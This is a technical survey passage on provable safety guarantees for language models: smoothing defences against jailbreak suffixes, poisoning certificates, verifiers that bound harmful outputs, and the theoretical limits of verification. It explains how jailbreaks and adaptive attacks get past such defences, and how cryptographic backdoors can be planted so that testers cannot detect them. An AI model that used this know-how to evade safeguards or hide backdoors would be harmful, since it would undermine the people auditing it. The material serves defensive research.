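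DistilBERT passed 98.3% of harmless prompts even with blocks of up to 30 tokens, probably because its training data included shortened harmless prompts labelled as harmless. The test prompts were also easy, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie.

The guarantee itself causes some false alarms, because it requires the system to block a harmful request followed by any short addition. Erasing the end of "How do I kill my neighbour's weeds?" leaves "How do I kill my neighbour", which a good filter should flag. A better filter would not help, because "'s weeds?" is a short addition and the system must therefore block the full question. Teaching the filter to accept the shortened question would let the question about weeds through, but it would also remove the guarantee for the question about killing a neighbour. This conflict arises because harmfulness is non-smooth, meaning that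 a few tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

### SmoothLLM and fragile attacks

Erase-and-check protects a filter, whereas *SmoothLLM* (2023) applies voting to the language model's answers. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each and generates an answer to each. A classifier labels each answer as jailbroken, meaning the model complied with a forbidden request, or not jailbroken. The system then returns an answer whose label matches the majority.

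If each copy has a probability α of producing a safe answer, the defence succeeds with probability

Σₜ C(N, t)·αᵗ·(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N.

To bound α, *SmoothLLM* assumes that the attacker's suffix is k-unstable, which means that changing k or more of its characters always defeats the attack. It is then easy to calculate the probability that a random edit changes at least k characters of the suffix. This certificate covers only k-unstable attacks, unlike the masking theorem, which covers every replacement within its edit budget.

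Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. The attack success rate declined gradually as they changed more characters and did not drop to zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with randomly placed changes, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which levels off at 1.3%. They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack with at least k changed characters still succeeds with probability at most ε.

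In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation accepts ε = 5%, for which the curve gives k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and each copy has 24 changed characters. The probability that at least six of these fall in the suffix is about 97.8%, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. They recommend ten copies for a 95% success rate, but by the formula three copies give 98.6% and ten give more than 99.99%.

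These high figures are valid only if the 5% limit holds for each suffix separately, but the measured rates are averages over many attack prompts. If 5% of suffixes survived all character changes and the rest never did, the average would still be 5%. Those surviving suffixes would win every vote, and the defence would succeed 95% of the time however many copies it used.

ε also has to be measured for each attack and model. PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request, needs a higher k than GCG for the same ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence, so the certificate would not apply to a suffix designed to survive character changes. Adaptive attacks have beaten most of the published defences that researchers have tried them on.

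### Two certificates for larger models

Two papers from 2026 report token- or word-level certificates for models much larger than the text classifiers in earlier work, but both proofs have gaps.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certified answers from GPT-3.5, which it could query only through the model's public interface. The method replaces random words with synonyms instead of masks, groups the resulting texts by meaning and counts the votes in the largest group. With 1,000 copies per input and 95% confidence, it certified an average of 1.58 word changes for SST, 3.51 for AG News and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. RanMASK averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. CluCERT produced the copies about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that used a language model to fill in masked words.

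The masking proof works because a hidden word has no influence on the copy. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so if an attacker changes "great" to "awful", the copies will contain synonyms of "awful". The proof in the longer version, *CluCERT* (2025), nevertheless treats the two copies as identical, and it estimates a factor like β by assuming independence. The certified number also applies to a shortened text containing only the words a language model ranked as most important, and an edit to the full text could change which words are selected. The averages are useful for comparing how stable the methods are, but they don't guarantee how many edits the original prompts can withstand.

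Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) address jailbreaks directly in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to decide whether to refuse a request when some of the user's tokens are hidden. The main version keeps 70% of the user's tokens in each copy of the prompt. They report certified accuracy of 92.1% for one changed token and 73.5% for five, with 100,000 copies per prompt and 99.9% confidence. The certification runs took about 450 GPU-hours.

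These certified rates do not follow from the proof. When each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, any given token appears in 70% of the copies. If an attacker changes one token and every copy containing it switches from refusal to compliance, a unanimous vote for refusal becomes a 70% majority for compliance. The proof therefore requires the winning label to lead by more than 2(1 − ρ). For one changed token that is 1.4, but no lead can exceed 1. The theorem as printed requires a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, or 0.4. Even that condition would allow at most seven changed tokens with 100,000 copies, but the paper reports an average of 14.6.

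To give a valid certificate for five changed tokens, the defence would have to keep less than about 13% of the tokens. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the model scored 34.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when the defence kept 10% of the tokens, and 68.3% when it kept 90%. Guessing would score 25%. The defence did reduce the success rate of the GCG attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this is an empirical result and does not guarantee robustness.

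### Edits that change the meaning

An edit budget limits how many words change, which is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. A voting classifier of medical advice might have a valid certificate that covers replacing any one word in the earlier sentence about painkillers and wine. It must then give the same verdict when "unsafe" replaces "safe", so it gets one of the two versions wrong. The paraphrase "You can drink wine while on this medication" changes nearly every word, so a budget of a few words doesn't cover it.

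The same limit applies to jailbreaks. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, point out that certificates of this kind give no guarantee when the whole prompt is fluent text and its harmful content is not contained in a short, removable part. Erase-and-check can still catch such a prompt if its filter recognises it.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Voting can also protect against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends an earlier method for classifiers to text generation. The training data is divided into separate parts, one model is trained on each, and the models vote on every token. Changing one training example affects only one model, and so at most one vote per token. If the winning token leads by at least 2k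 + 1 votes, k changed examples cannot overturn the result. For example, if 14 of 20 models vote for one token, four for the runner-up and two for other tokens, the result is safe against four changed examples.

Ghitu and Wicker call an output stable if the attacker cannot change it at all, and valid if the attacker cannot produce a specified harmful output. Suppose 11 models choose "You" as the next token, 9 choose "To" and none chooses the harmful token. One changed vote could produce a tie between "You" and "To", so the output is not certified as stable against even one changed example. The harmful token would need at least seven changed votes to tie for the lead, so the output is valid against six changed examples.

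In their largest experiment, they fine-tuned 500 copies of a language model with 1 billion parameters to choose among software tools, each on 100 examples. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to make the system call a different valid tool. A certified call can still be wrong, since the system chose the right tool for only 67% of the requests. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

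Longer answers are harder to certify. With 20 models trained on people's preferences between answers, simple voting guaranteed on average only about the first six tokens against one changed example, and less than one token against nine. Guarantees against specified harmful answers covered 20–25 tokens for one changed example and 8–9 for nine. Considering 100 prompts together gives better figures because the attacker has to use the same changes against all of them, but this guarantees only that a certain share of the 100 are safe, not which ones.

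The voting systems also resisted much larger attacks than the certificates cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the success rate of one attack fell from 48.9% against a single model to 5.7% against the vote. The certificates don't cover manipulated prompts or tampering with the base model's training data. All 500 tool-calling models start from the same base model, so poisoning it could affect every vote.

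## Bounds on a model's possible answers to one prompt

A verifier can also keep the prompt fixed and examine the answers the model might give. This avoids regions and relaxations, because the prompt and the answers stay discrete. The model gives the probability of every possible next token, so a program can add up the probabilities of the answers it has checked. The resulting bounds are certain, unlike confidence bounds from random samples.

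### The answer tree

The possible answers to one prompt form a tree. The root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and each path ends at a stop token or a length limit. A forward pass on a partial answer gives the probability of each possible next token.

During a search of this tree, let A be the total probability of the answers that the checker has accepted, B that of the answers it has rejected, and U that of everything still unexplored. These add up to 1. The chance P of an acceptable answer is lowest if everything unexplored is unacceptable, and highest if all of it is acceptable:

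A ≤ P ≤ A + U = 1 − B.

Suppose the search has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.85 and unacceptable answers with a total probability of 0.02, leaving 0.13 unexplored. P then lies in [0.85, 0.98], so it may or may not reach a required 0.90. If the search then finds another 0.06 acceptable, the limits become [0.91, 0.98] and the prompt meets the threshold, whatever the remaining answers contain. If it instead finds another 0.09 unacceptable, the upper limit falls to 0.89 and the prompt fails.

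Some checkers can reject a partial answer. If the answer so far contains a forbidden word, every continuation contains it too, so the search can reject the whole branch. It can't accept a branch early, because a later token might break the rule. Proving that a prompt is dangerous therefore often takes less work than proving that it is safe. Early rejection is valid only if later text can't repair a violation. For example, an answer that states a myth may be acceptable if it goes on to correct it, so a checker would have to read the whole answer.

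In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) built trees of this kind from the few most likely tokens at each step and pooled all other tokens in a single "unexplored" outcome. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) used the same construction to compare four models that seemed equally safe. When the software always took the most likely token, none gave a harmful answer to any of 100 harmful requests. The researchers then followed up to two tokens at each step for eight steps, which gives at most 256 continuations. The probability they found for harmful continuations ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

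Eight tokens are little evidence of how an answer will end, and another language model judged them. Still, among 540 combinations of a request and a jailbreak template, those with higher scores tended to produce more harmful answers when Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each. Repeated sampling can also reveal harmful answers that are missed when only one answer is checked. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but that at least one of 10,000 random answers was harmful for 74% of them.

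### Exploring the most probable branches first

A search can explore only a tiny part of the tree, so the order matters. BEAVER, the verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, always expands the most probable unfinished answer. In the version of November 2026, they illustrate this with a toy model that answers a request to list files with a computer command. The checker rejects any command that deletes files, changes permissions or reads the password file. These are the answers that BEAVER classifies:

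| Forward passes so far | Answer | Probability | Verdict | Limits on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ls -la | 0.30 | acceptable | [0.30, 1.00] |
| 3 | ls | 0.18 | acceptable | [0.48, 1.00] |
| 7 | echo ~ | 0.10 | acceptable | [0.58, 1.00] |
| 8 | rm -rf /home | 0.09 | unacceptable | [0.58, 0.91] |

BEAVER stops here because no remaining piece has a probability above the chosen tolerance of 0.08, although together the pieces still total 0.33. If the checker also rejected partial answers, BEAVER would immediately discard everything that starts with the delete command "rm". It would then need only five passes, and the upper limit would fall to 0.83.

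Wadhwa and colleagues prove that, for any checker, no verifier that expands one partial answer per forward pass can reach a given tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER. Adding a token never makes an answer more probable, so if a partial answer's probability is above the tolerance, so is that of every shorter partial answer it extends. Any verifier of this kind has to expand all the partial answers above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

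BEAVER does not necessarily reach a verdict as quickly as possible. With a threshold of 90%, the toy prompt is still undecided after eight passes, because the upper limit is 0.91. A search that explored "rm" first would need only four passes to find that all its continuations, with a total probability of 0.12, are unacceptable. That would lower the upper limit to 0.88, which is below the threshold and settles the question. A search guided by a good guess about where the violations are can therefore reach a verdict sooner than one that follows the optimal order.

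### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with 300 prompts for each of three tasks:

- Privacy: the model completes a list of email addresses, and the checker rejects any real address from the Enron email archive. Answers have at most 16 tokens.
- Code: the model continues a C or C++ program, and 64 rules look for insecure patterns. Answers have at most 32 tokens.
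- Toxicity: the model finishes a provocative sentence, and the classifier Detoxify scores the answer after every token. Answers have at most 32 tokens.

Each prompt also contained instructions designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as a statement that swear words are preferred. The results therefore don't describe ordinary use. A prompt counts as risky if the upper bound on P is below 0.9, safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and open otherwise.

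| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The smallest model did best on toxicity by a wide margin but was close to Gemma on code, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another. On privacy, all five models were similar, with 145 to 162 risky prompts each.

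Up to 10% of the answers to a prompt labeled "safe" can still be unacceptable. A stricter threshold would leave more prompts undecided, because the unexplored probability would have to be smaller.

Verifying one code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes. Because BEAVER handled 32 prompts at once, a set of 300 took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two processors for Llama-3.3-70B). For toxicity prompts, running Detoxify took almost three quarters of the time.

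More computation settles some of the open prompts, but slowly. For Qwen3-4B on code, reducing the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of forward passes from 219 to 6,126 and cut the number of open prompts from 176 to 99. Most of the newly settled prompts were safe.

### A weak baseline

On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a baseline that samples answers at random, using less than a quarter of the forward passes. The baseline is a weak comparison because it ignores most of the information in its samples.

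For each distinct answer it draws, the baseline adds the answer's probability to A or B. It ignores repeated answers and the rate at which the checker rejects answers. With a limit of 2,500 forward passes, it can draw about 78 answers of 32 tokens. If each has a probability of 0.001, together they account for only 7.8% of the total probability, even if the checker rejects every one. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, the baseline's average limits on P were [0.020, 0.954], whereas BEAVER's were [0.031, 0.317].

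Wadhwa and colleagues present this baseline as the verifier that sampling-based evaluation provides, but evaluators normally count how many sampled answers fail and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate. If 14 of 78 answers are unacceptable, the 95% interval lies entirely above 10%, so the prompt is risky by the same definition. On the toxicity prompts, unacceptable answers made up at least 68% of Gemma's probability on average. At a 68% failure rate, about 53 of 78 answers would fail, and the interval would be roughly 56–78%.

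For most of Gemma's prompts, a standard statistical test on sampled answers would probably reach the same verdict as BEAVER, even with BEAVER's smaller number of forward passes. BEAVER used an average of 595 passes on these prompts, enough to sample about 18 full answers. Six failures among those answers would be enough for the verdict, and the expected number is about 12.

Such a verdict could be wrong by chance. With 300 prompts and a 2.5% chance of error on each, up to seven or eight false findings of risk would be expected. Testers can reduce this number by requiring more confidence. At 99.9% confidence, 19 failures in 78 answers are enough for a finding of risk. BEAVER's bounds cannot be wrong by chance, but the ratio of 7.6 measures its advantage over another method of computing guaranteed bounds, not over ordinary testing.

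BEAVER has a clearer advantage when a few answers hold most of the probability. On the privacy task, it needed 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt, and the average gap between its lower and upper limits was at most 0.043. When P is near one half, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval that narrow requires about 2,000 sampled answers.

### Steering the search toward harm

If the model has been trained to refuse, its most probable branches may contain no harmful answers, so Nazeri and colleagues search where harm seems likely. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt, average the model's activations over each group, and use the difference between the two averages as a "harmful direction". The search scores every partial answer by combining its probability with how closely its activations point in that direction, then expands the highest-scoring one. Half of the budget goes to this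 search and half to completing the most promising partial answers.

The harmful direction may be a poor guide, but that doesn't affect the validity of the result. It only decides which branches to examine, and the probabilities come from the unaltered model. Different answers can't occur at the same time, so their probabilities add up. Any set of distinct harmful answers therefore gives a certain lower limit on the total chance of harm. (The printed pseudocode omits the removal of finished branches, which an implementation needs so that it doesn't count the same answer twice.)

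In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a temperature of 1.0, random sampling found no harmful answer, so the Clopper–Pearson interval ran from 0 to 5.2%. The steered search proved that the chance of a harmful answer was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million. For Phi-4 and a similar prompt, the lower limit was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. At that rate, a service that answered the prompt a billion times a day would give one harmful answer about every 120 years on average.

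The true rate may be far higher than such a limit. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for ways to rob a bank, 8.6% of the answers sampled randomly at temperature 1.0 were harmful. The sampling interval had a lower limit of 2.4%, while the limit proved by the steered search was only 4 × 10⁻⁹. When harmful answers are common, a few random samples are more informative than the search.

The method can show that a model is dangerous but never that it is safe. It adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds, so the total is a lower limit, and the true chance of harm could be anything from that limit up to 100%. If it finds none, the limit is zero, but there may be harmful answers in branches it didn't visit. A very small positive limit is also weak evidence of danger, because a language model gives almost every string of text some tiny probability.

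Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with the steered search on 50 prompts per task, using their own implementation of the steered search. With Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, BEAVER certified 47 prompts as risky and the steered search certified 20. With Qwen3-4B, the numbers were 8 and 6. They tested only whether the rate of harm exceeded 10%, whereas the steered search was designed for harm that is too rare to find by sampling.

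Searching for particular answers works best when each of them is fairly probable. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) looked for passages that a model has memorised from its training data. Their search keeps only the most probable partial answers at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished answers that are close to the original text. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, it proved that the chance of such an answer was at least about 1%, which was 89% of the value estimated from random sampling. The search took about as much computation as generating 20 random answers, which would typically include no match. Like the steered search, it gives a lower limit that may be zero.

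Angell and colleagues also steer a model toward harmful answers, but they do this for importance sampling. Their method can estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 answers, but it gives no guaranteed bound.

### Long answers, settings and checkers

Building an answer tree requires the model's next-token probabilities. Developers have these for their own models, and anyone can compute them for open-weight models. But someone who can only send prompts to a commercial service generally cannot use BEAVER.

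Length is a more basic obstacle. If the most likely token always has a probability of 0.95, the most probable 32-token answer has a probability of about 19%, but the most probable 300-token answer has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. With BEAVER's tolerance of 0.001, the search would stop before it completed any answer of that length. The lower limit would stay at zero, so the prompt could never be certified safe. BEAVER instead cuts off every answer at 16 or 32 tokens and treats the result as complete, so a "safe" verdict does not cover anything the model would write after that.

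Varied wording causes the same problem in short answers, because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a small probability. In a test of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, 301 of one model's reasoning texts on toxicity contained a decision to refuse. BEAVER could certify the answer as safe for only one of them.

The limits also apply to only one decoding setting, which in the main results is temperature 1 with the model's unaltered probabilities. For Qwen3-4B on code, Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the test at a temperature of 0.7 with unlikely tokens excluded. The number of safe prompts rose from 53 to 189, and only nine remained open. Always taking the most likely token left none open. Verification also took less computation in both of these settings. Even with identical settings, three to six of the 300 verdicts changed between runs, because the software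 running the model doesn't return exactly the same probabilities each time.

A guaranteed bound on what a checker accepts does not guarantee a bound on harm, because the checker can misjudge answers. In an earlier experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, raising Detoxify's toxicity threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts from 243 to 201 out of 318. Nazeri and colleagues mostly used lists of words as checkers. For a prompt about hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi, any answer that mentioned the network tool Scapy counted as harmful, which would include a refusal to explain it. The checker would also miss a harmful answer that avoided the listed words.

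### From one prompt to many

To draw conclusions about more than one prompt, Wadhwa and colleagues define a distribution of prompts, draw 300 at random and run BEAVER on each. For toxicity, the distribution consists of 50 requests, each combined with 100 sets of adversarial instructions. They use the number of prompts that BEAVER labels risky to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share it would label risky in the whole distribution. The bounds for each prompt are still certain, but the conclusion about the distribution is statistical, because another random draw could have contained more or fewer risky prompts.

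| Model | Risky share, toxicity | Risky share, code | Risky share, privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 14–23% | 29–40% | 45–57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90–96% | 33–45% | 43–54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83–91% | 34–46% | 48–60% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26–37% | 27–38% | 47–58% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90–96% | 46–57% | 45–56% |

Only the lower ends of these 95% intervals are also valid for the true share of risky prompts, because BEAVER never labels a prompt risky by mistake but may leave risky prompts open. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, BEAVER labeled 54 prompts risky and left 104 open. Counting all 158 as risky raises the upper limit on the true share from 23% to about 58%.

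These particular distributions are small enough to check without sampling. They contain 5,000 toxicity prompts, 4,096 code prompts and 10,000 privacy prompts. At the average speeds that Wadhwa and colleagues report, BEAVER could process all of them in about 12 hours per model. This would give an exact count of risky, safe and open prompts, with no need for a confidence level, but only for prompts built from these templates. A distribution that represented what real users or attackers write would be far too large to check in full.

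Sampling is also needed when a model reasons at length before it answers, because the reasoning is too long to enumerate. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning texts for each of ten prompts per task and ran BEAVER only on the answer that follows each one. On code, even when the draft program in the reasoning passed the checker, BEAVER certified the final answer as risky after 11 of 49 such texts from one model and 80 of 164 from another. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line, and the model wrote that line in its answer.

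## Theoretical limits and the dispute over proof as a basis for safety

Certified radii in transformers shrink with depth, and answer trees grow too quickly to explore in full. Better engineering may ease these problems, but theorems from complexity theory and cryptography describe limits that apply to every possible verifier. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the model, the inputs or what the verifier can access.

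### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by translating a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. No known method solves every such puzzle quickly. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For this clause it computes

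y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))),

which is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The network then adds up the results for all n clauses. The sum reaches n only if some choice satisfies every clause, so a verifier that could always decide whether the sum stays below n would also solve the puzzle.

The specification also has to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Otherwise, setting every variable to 0.5 would give each clause a total of 1.5 and make every y equal to 1, even if the puzzle has no solution. The expression that Katz and colleagues printed to exclude these inputs fails, because 0.5 also satisfies it. The theorem still holds, because the specification can instead require x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero, which for x from 0 to 1 happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

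Networks with few inputs are easier to verify, but the work can grow quickly as inputs are added. Each ReLU in a single hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, and n such boundaries cut a space with d inputs into a number of pieces that grows roughly as nᵈ. With 300 ReLUs and five inputs, there are at most about 20 billion pieces, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations of ReLU states. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that enumerating these pieces is essentially the best possible method in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Even approximating a network's maximum output to within a fixed factor is NP-hard.

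These theorems concern the hardest networks of a given size, so a particular network may be easier to verify. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs, which made the search space at least ten times smaller. Training methods such as interval bound propagation (IBP) can also produce networks that are easy to verify.

### Transformers and texts of any length

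For transformers, theorists usually ask whether any text can make the model give a certain answer. Many safety questions have this form, such as whether a filter ever accepts a message with a missing password.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that no algorithm can always decide this question for an idealised class of transformers. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle with rules for which tiles may lie beside or below each other. The puzzle is to decide whether the tiles can fill a triangle of some size, starting and ending with given tiles. No algorithm solves every such puzzle, because rows of tiles can record the steps of any computer program.

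Sälzer and colleagues wrote the triangle as a text, row by row, with one token per tile. They built a four-layer transformer that accepts a text only if it describes a valid tiling. Its attention heads look up each tile's neighbours. The tile to the right is the next token, and in a row of n tiles, the tile below is n tokens later. Deciding whether this transformer accepts at least one text would therefore solve the puzzle.

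The proof relies on hard attention, in which a token attends only to the positions with the highest score, and on detailed information about positions. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) obtained the same result for ordinary softmax attention with two layers and no information about word order. They showed that such transformers can check whether the token counts in a text satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, a model could accept a text exactly when x² − 2y² = 1, where x is the number of a's and y the number of b's. The text "aaabb" passes, since 9 − 8 = 1. No algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution, so none can decide for every such transformer whether there is any text it accepts.

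Both results require texts of unlimited length and precision that grows with the text. Deployed models have neither, so the question is always decidable for them in principle, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required. The 2024 paper by Sälzer and colleagues also covers this case. With fixed precision and position codes that repeat, a transformer can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so some passages can be deleted from a very long accepted text without changing the verdict. If the model accepts anything, it accepts a text whose length is at most exponential in the size of the model, so a complete verifier could try all texts up to that length. With a fixed limit on length, the problem is still NP-complete.

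Some small transformers with fixed precision accept only enormously long texts. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied models in which each token attends to a single other token, chosen only from earlier tokens or only from later ones. They built transformers that accept a text only if it works as a counter. The shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, although the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n. For n = 10, that is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ tokens. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text, or whether two of them always agree, can take memory exponential in their size.

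Models that write out intermediate steps are even harder to analyse. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers can use such steps to carry out any computation, given a suitable encoding of relative positions and unlimited room to write. Predicting what such a model will eventually write is therefore as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that only a few works address the verification of transformers and that general conditions for decidability remain unexplored.

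### Verifiers that can only run the model

An outside tester often cannot see a model's weights. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, state that a sound verifier without access to the weights may need a number of runs proportional to the number of allowed inputs. They don't prove this, but a short argument does. Suppose a verifier certifies a model after running it on every allowed prompt except one. Another model could give the same answers to all those prompts and fail on the remaining one. The verifier would get the same results and certify that model too, so it isn't sound.

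Choosing prompts at random helps only a little, because a verifier that tries half of them still misses a single bad prompt half the time. Knowing that the model is a neural network doesn't help much either, since one neuron can single out one exact prompt. Let gᵢ be 1 if the token at position i matches that prompt and 0 otherwise. Then

ReLU(g₁ + g₂ + … + g₂₀ − 19)

is 1 for one 20-token prompt and 0 for every other.

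The argument doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the weights, as bound propagation does. It also doesn't rule out exhaustive search when the list of prompts is short, or confidence bounds when rare failures are tolerable.

### Planted backdoors

A dishonest developer can exploit the limits of testing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant digits, without the bank noticing.

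One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company adds a component to the classifier that treats part of each application as a message and the last few digits as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's decision. Without the secret key, no efficient method can find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who reads the weights still can't find a valid signature, but may notice the component that checks for one.

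Another construction resists inspection of the weights as well. It applies to classifiers with one hidden layer of the form

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ·cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

An honest developer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a bell curve and trains only the weights wᵢ. In simplified terms, a dishonest developer picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer. Distinguishing these vectors from an honest developer's is as hard as certain lattice problems that newer forms of cryptography rely on. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

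These networks are much simpler than language models, and training never changes their first-layer weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend white-box undetectability to a restricted class of deep networks with discrete inputs. They also point out a weakness in the cosine construction: an attacker without the key can efficiently find changes at least as damaging as those the backdoor provides. They consider an existing construction for a class of language models far from practical.

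Goldwasser and colleagues see undetectable backdoors as a major obstacle to certifying robustness. If a training method always produces robust classifiers, but someone can undetectably backdoor it so that every input has an adversarial example nearby, a sound verifier must reject the backdoored classifiers. An efficient one must also reject almost all of the robust classifiers, because otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor.

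If a verifier has soundly proved that no change of up to ε alters the label of an image, then no backdoor can work on that image with a change that small. A training method therefore can't hide this kind of backdoor in networks that reliably get such proofs. The protection is much weaker for a language model, because a trigger can be any phrase, not just a small change to a known prompt.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent leaves unchanged. They suggest checking the whole training process, including the source of its random numbers. They also analyse adding random noise to inputs, as in randomized smoothing, which works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

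### Backdoors learned from examples

Most research on backdoors in language models concerns poisoned training data, where the attacker has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot hide the trigger rule cryptographically if the rule enters training only through the labels of examples. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so the attacker's training fails if the rule is too hard to learn. Otherwise, a defender who knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers about as reliably as the backdoored model does.

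Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together. When the rule came from a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

The theorem assumes the defender has representative examples of triggers, which someone who only suspects a backdoor doesn't have. It also excludes attackers who write the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues.

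### Proofs that use the mechanism

If researchers understand how a model works, they can sometimes write a proof about its performance that is much shorter than one that checks every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this on small transformers that output the largest of K numbers. The inputs are discrete, and the proofs give a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all of them, not a guarantee for a region around one input.

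With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, for example, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the model on each gives its exact accuracy. Suppose the model is known to attend most strongly to the largest number and copy it to the output. If one ignores the order of the numbers, the attention scores depend only on pairs of numbers, so there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 of them. Another 4,096 values describe how attending to each number affects the score of each possible output. A proof can bound these two sets of values separately and combine the results, without checking each of the 16.8 million inputs.

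A shorter proof can give a weaker bound. An empty proof takes no computation but guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%, while exhaustive search is exact but takes the most computation. The experiments gave preliminary evidence that more understanding of the mechanism makes proofs more efficient, and that a more accurate account of it gives a tighter bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to grade explanations, since a wrong account leads to a loose bound or a long proof.

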